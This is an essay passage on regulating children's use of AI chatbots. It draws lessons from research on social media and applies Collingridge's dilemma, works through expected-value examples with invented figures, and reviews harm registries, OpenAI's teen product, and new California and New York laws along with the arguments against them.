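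Of the 355 articles on social media that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski classified, 82% dealt with social media or screen time in general, without naming a platform. The same thing is starting to happen in AI research. Folk and Dunn's measure of social chatbot use combined seeking company with asking for advice on life decisions, and Zhao's team blocked more than thirty AI assistants at once. Both choices were reasonable for a first study. But a company won't know what to fix if such studies find harm, and a parent won't know whether a finding of no harm applies to a child who talks to a chatbot girlfriend every night.

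Researchers could also easily repeat the mistake of relying on people's memory. Teenagers are poor judges of their own screen time, and adults may be no better at judging their chatbot use. In Zhao's trial, participants reported a lasting drop in their use of AI that did not clearly appear in the ChatGPT records. If researchers only ask people how often they use a chatbot, the answers may reflect how people like to see themselves.

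Quicker studies won't necessarily bring quicker agreement. Kelly's and Orben's teams published opposite conclusions about the same British teenagers in the same month, so having data did not settle the question. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggest that reviewers of such evidence should say what would change their conclusions and work with colleagues who disagree. Reviewers of AI research could do this before the first large studies of children are finished, while neither side knows whose view the results will support.

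## Deciding about AI before the evidence is complete

Even with faster research, nobody will know for years how growing up with chatbots affects a child. Lawmakers, companies and parents have to decide before then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the damage was obvious,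 so much depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that interest groups form around a technology and obstruct attempts to control it.

Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, a quality he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched any one becomes. A school that rents a homework chatbot for a year and keeps its textbooks can back out more easily than one that throws out the textbooks and signs a ten-year contract.

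Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerates our ignorance, because few technologies are entirely new. People could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. Chatbots, too, are only partly new. We have learned from social media to expect trouble when a company profits from holding users' attention, but not much about what happens to someone who confides in software for ten years.

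### What became expensive to change about phones

Most of the design choices critics now object to are in apps, not the phone itself. The table shows three of these design choices and one choice about phones at school.

| Choice | Around 2010 | By about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users their age | Instagram had just launched and had few users | Instagram had more than a billion users when it began asking new ones for a date of birth, in December 2019 |
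| How the app makes money | Instagram carried no advertising until 2013 | Advertising brought in about 98% of the revenue of Facebook, Instagram's owner |
| The order of posts | Instagram showed the newest first until 2016 | Software chose the order, and many people earned a living from posts that it favoured |
| Phones at school | Most teenagers had no smartphone | Nearly all had one, and many parents expected to be able to reach them |

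The software is still easy to change. An engineer could turn off autoplay about as easily in 2020 as in 2010, but by 2020 the company stood to lose far more advertising revenue from doing so. Meta agreed to many such changes for teenagers only when it settled with US states.

New York City gave up an inexpensive measure in 2015 when it lifted its ban on phones in schools, partly because parents wanted to reach their children. A state law brought restrictions back ten years later.

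The dilemma explains only part of what went wrong with phones, because some people knew what to change while change was still easy. Tristan Harris gave his warning at Google in 2013, the year Instagram began to carry advertising, and Google took five years to act. Better forecasts would not have helped much unless someone had a reason to act on them.

### What late evidence about phones implies for AI

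In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) argued in *To Move Forward with AI* that Congress had a "narrow window" before generative AI became as hard to hold to account as social media. They quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had told a hearing that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media".

It is tempting to go further and argue that because phones proved harmful late, people must be missing AI's harms now. That doesn't follow. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 30% chance that chatbots seriously harm children. If they do, there might still be an 80% chance that four years of research finds nothing clear, given how slow research on social media was. If they don't, the chance of finding nothing clear might be 95%, since some studies give false alarms. After four years without a clear finding:

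chance of serious harm = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27

A lack of evidence should reassure us very little, because it lowers the chance of harm only from 30% to 27%. It can't raise that chance, though. The history of phones is a good reason to distrust early reassurance about AI, but it doesn't make missing evidence a sign of hidden harm.

Phones are a poor source for the starting figure of 30%, because people choose them as an example when they think phones turned out to be harmful. Someone who started from comic books, or from the fear that phones cause brain tumours, would pick a lower figure. A fair estimate would count every technology that once caused alarm, but nobody has a reliable list, because researchers never properly tested many of the old fears. The claim that phones proved harmful also goes further than the evidence, which mostly concerns social media and shows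 small average effects alongside some severe individual cases.

AI also differs from social media in its benefits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that it is "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI for teenagers, because they use it for tutoring and homework help. She therefore doubts that daily limits or night-time cut-offs suit chatbots. A two-hour limit does a teenager more harm if it cuts off help the night before an exam than if it ends an evening of scrolling.

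Her argument is persuasive against time limits but weaker against rules on particular features, since a chatbot can explain algebra without professing love for the pupil. The benefits of tutoring also depend on the design, since only the unrestricted chatbot lowered exam scores in the Turkish school experiment. Appel thinks that, for the purposes of regulation, AI and social media differ mostly in degree. That seems right for transparency, because outsiders can't see how either technology decides what to show people.

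The case for some rules doesn't need the analogy, and that is the best reply to all these objections. Experiments have already found that flattering chatbots make people surer they are right and less willing to apologise. A lawmaker who wants to restrict flattery can cite those experiments without mentioning Instagram. They measure effects over minutes, though, so they support a rule on flattery better than a ban on chatbots.

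Supporters of early action also say that design is easier to change now than it will be later. This argument is stronger for the business model and users' attachments, which may become fixed well before the software does. Companies replace their models every couple of years, which gives them regular chances to change how a chatbot behaves. But OpenAI has already begun to sell advertising, and the outcry when it withdrew GPT-4o showed that some users resist changes to a chatbot they are attached to.

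### A worked example

A lawmaker can't wait for certainty, but can work out how much certainty is enough. Suppose a state is considering a rule on chatbots for children. All the figures are invented:

- *p*, the chance that the chatbots do serious harm, is 30%.
- *H*, the yearly cost of that harm if it exists, is $10 billion.
- *s*, the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, is 25%.
- *C*, the yearly cost of the rule, is $0.5 billion, including the benefits that children lose.

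expected gain per year = *p* × *s* × *H* − *C* = 0.3 × 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 = $0.25 billion

The rule breaks even when *p* = *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*) = 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 20%. The state should act if it thinks harm is more than 20% likely, which is far short of proof. But if children evade the rule, as many have evaded Australia's age limit, it might prevent only 10% of the harm, and the state would then need to think harm is more than 50% likely.

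Next, compare acting with waiting over 20 years. Suppose research settles the question after ten years whatever the state does, and the state then has the rule only if the chatbots are harmful. In that case the rule gains 2.5 − 0.5 = $2 billion a year. In billions of dollars:

wait ten years = 10 × 2*p* = 20*p*

act now and reconsider after ten years = 10 × (2.5*p* − 0.5) + 20*p* = 45*p* − 5

These are equal at 20%, as before. Lock-in changes the result. Suppose that after ten years without a rule, families and companies depend on the chatbots so heavily that the same rule would prevent only 10% of the harm and cost $0.8 billion. The rule would then gain $0.2 billion a year, so waiting would be worth 2*p* instead of 20*p*, and acting now would be better whenever *p* exceeds 12%.

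Laws can become locked in too. Firms that sell age checks, for example, may lobby to keep a rule that requires them. If the state could never repeal its rule, acting now would be worth 20 × (2.5*p* − 0.5) = 50*p* − 10. If the technology did not become locked in, the state would then need to be 33% sure to justify acting now. Collingridge's advice therefore applies to the rule as well as the chatbot, and an expiry date is a simple way to make a law easier to correct.

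The state could also run a trial first. Suppose a one-year trial costs $0.05 billion and settles the question. The state would go without a rule for that year and then have the right policy for 19 years, which is worth 38*p* − 0.05 billion dollars.

| Gain over 20 years, in billions of dollars | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years | 2.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 |
| Wait ten years, with lock-in | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
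| Act now, reconsider after ten years | −0.50 | 8.50 | 31.00 |
| One-year trial, then decide | 3.75 | 11.35 | 30.35 |

The trial is worth the delay unless the state is already more than about 71% sure of harm. Above that, the trial is so likely to confirm what the state believes that the loss from a year's delay outweighs the benefit of the information.

No real trial is this accurate. If a trial missed half of all real harms, its value at 30% would fall to $8.65 billion, hardly more than the value of acting at once. A year is long enough to test whether a chatbot makes pupils worse at maths, but much too short to test whether it leaves them with fewer friends at 25. The case for running a trial first is therefore strong for homework tools but weak for AI companions.

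A state can also combine the two by applying the rule in randomly chosen districts for a year. Children in those districts get the protection immediately, and researchers can compare them with children in the other districts.

The example oversimplifies by measuring a child's death and a lost hour of tutoring in the same unit and by treating harm as all or nothing, but it helps show where people disagree. Jonathan Haidt thinks *p* is high and *C* is low, while many of his critics think he underestimates *C*. More research on *p* alone would not settle their disagreement about *C*.

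### Acting on less than proof

Amy Orben and Nathan Matias have proposed putting this reasoning into practice through what they call minimum viable evidence. According to the University of Cambridge, policymakers and researchers would adjust how much evidence of harm they require before testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the threshold. Testing a remedy is a smaller commitment than imposing it on everyone, so the threshold can be lower than for a law.

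The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. At present a company can benefit from missing evidence, but under this system, hiding a study such as Meta's Project Mercury would make it easier for others to start testing changes to the product. Deciding what counts as obstruction would be difficult. A panel would have to distinguish a large company that keeps its safety tests secret from a start-up that publishes none because it has no research staff.

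Orben and Matias also want public registries of harm. People already report polluted rivers and car crashes this way, and officials could add a question about AI to existing records, such as those on deaths or domestic violence. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related idea, a ranked list of unconfirmed harms. Items would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. Scientists could use it to choose what to study, and companies would get early notice of problems they might need to fix.

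The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one of the existing registries of AI incidents, which has collected more than 17,000 incidents from the news, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). But a registry based on news reports misses whatever journalists don't notice, such as a pupil who gradually stops asking friends for help.

Rowe's team, most of whom work at Google, looked for such harms in 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used an AI model to pick out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious worry about it, then sorted these into 12 categories. Complaints about AI agents that leaked private data became more common over the period, as did grief over AI companions that companies had withdrawn.

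To check the model, the researchers read 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. About 35 of the selected posts were about AI harm, which suggests that some 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were not. About one of the 50 rejected posts should have been selected. The paper reports that the model found 97% of relevant posts, but that figure is too high because the model rejected far more posts than it selected. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 of about five million, it missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of them. A check of 50 posts is too small to give a precise figure.

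Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than people in general. We can't tell from a collection of complaints how common a harm is. If 1,000 parents report that a chatbot made their child withdrawn, we still don't know how many children used it happily, or how many of the 1,000 would have withdrawn anyway. Reports also increase after a harm appears in the news. Registries are useful for noticing a problem early, but researchers need other methods to measure it.

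### Safeguards from companies

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The chatbot reminds users to take breaks. When a pupil seems to be avoiding the work in an assignment, it can direct them to a mode that asks guiding questions, much like the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment.

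This came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Instagram introduced its teen accounts in September 2024, almost 14 years after its launch. Both companies had taken smaller steps before. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021, and ChatGPT added parental controls in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. By either comparison, ChatGPT's safeguards came much sooner after launch, though OpenAI could copy much of the approach from social media. OpenAI was also under pressure, since Adam Raine's parents had sued it the month before it introduced parental controls.

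The protections have gaps. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* that OpenAI estimates ages from clues such as the kinds of questions people ask, without verifying them. It will therefore mistake some teenagers for adults. Parental controls work only if the teenager agrees to them, though the main safeguards apply either way. A teenager can also switch to another company's chatbot, which is one reason to want a law that covers all chatbots.

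### Laws and bills

American states have moved fastest. California's first law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to have their chatbots remind children at least every three hours to take a break. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

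On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a broader law, named after Adam Raine. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists its main requirements:

- Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot or substantially change one.
- They must tell a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.
- They must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, romantic role-play and responses that isolate a child from friends and family.
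- Independent auditors must check that companies comply, and the state's attorney general oversees a system for reporting incidents.
- Default time limits apply unless a parent changes them.

The reporting system is close to what Orben and Matias proposed, but the time limits are what Kreps warned about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in late June, lists default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. It also says that general assistants such as ChatGPT can count as companion chatbots, so a limit aimed at lonely late-night conversations could also cut off a pupil who is revising.

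New York went further on design with a law, signed on 28 October, that prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The chatbot may not flatter the child, encourage secrecy or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with them. The attorney general can ask a court to award damages or shut a chatbot down. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that providers must check users' ages by more than one method. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

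Congress has been slower. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a set of online safety bills in late June. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", and in August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these bills appears to have become law by the end of October, and any that Congress hasn't passed before its new term begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

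A federal law could also weaken state protections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Children would gain only if the federal duty were stricter than the state rules it replaced.

The earliest official action came in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the owner of Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app did not check ages. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025. The UK and Australia have since chosen age restrictions for some chatbots. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require humanlike chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

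### The case against early rules

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes the most detailed argument against these laws. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. The report argues that lawmakers are reusing methods that already failed for social media. Age checks make adults hand over personal information too, bans cut children off from useful tools, and time limits ignore what a child is using the chatbot for. Nearly 100 state bills could also leave companies with many conflicting rules.

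Ambrose supports some regulation. The report recommends rules for conversations about suicide, disclosure of paid content, better parental controls and more money for research. It also proposes a setting that tells every app the user is a child, which parents would switch on once when they set up the child's device. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the setting would protect only children whose parents use it.

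The evidence supports some of these objections more than others. Australia's experience gives good reason to doubt that weakly enforced age limits work, and Ambrose and Kreps are probably right about time limits. But the report also tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", even though flattery is one of the few chatbot harms that researchers have tested in large experiments.

Vague wording is a more practical problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law does not make clear where normal conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Telling a nervous pupil "good question" could count as flattery or as politeness. A company that fears a lawsuit may make its chatbot cold to all children, or exclude them. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports a similar complaint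 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about another law that California passed the same day, on addictive social media features. The group considers the law's definition broad enough to amount to a ban for under-16s.

Some opponents have more money at stake. The California Chamber of Commerce led a group of trade associations that opposed the chatbot bill unless lawmakers reduced its demands on companies. The Trump administration has argued that state rules could make American companies lose their lead in AI. That argument is stronger for rules on how companies train their models than for a rule on how a chatbot talks to a 13-year-old.

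Companies also influence the laws they accept. OpenAI backed California's law, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to get some of their main products exempted from state rules. An exemption can make sense for a chatbot that only tracks parcels, but if it covers a general assistant that teenagers confide in, the law won't apply to many of the conversations it was meant to make safer.

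One advantage of the varied state laws that Ambrose criticises is that researchers could compare teenagers living under different rules. From January 2027, New York will prohibit features that many other states still allow. Researchers would need to survey teenagers on both sides of the state line before the law takes effect, which is only about two months after the governor signed it.
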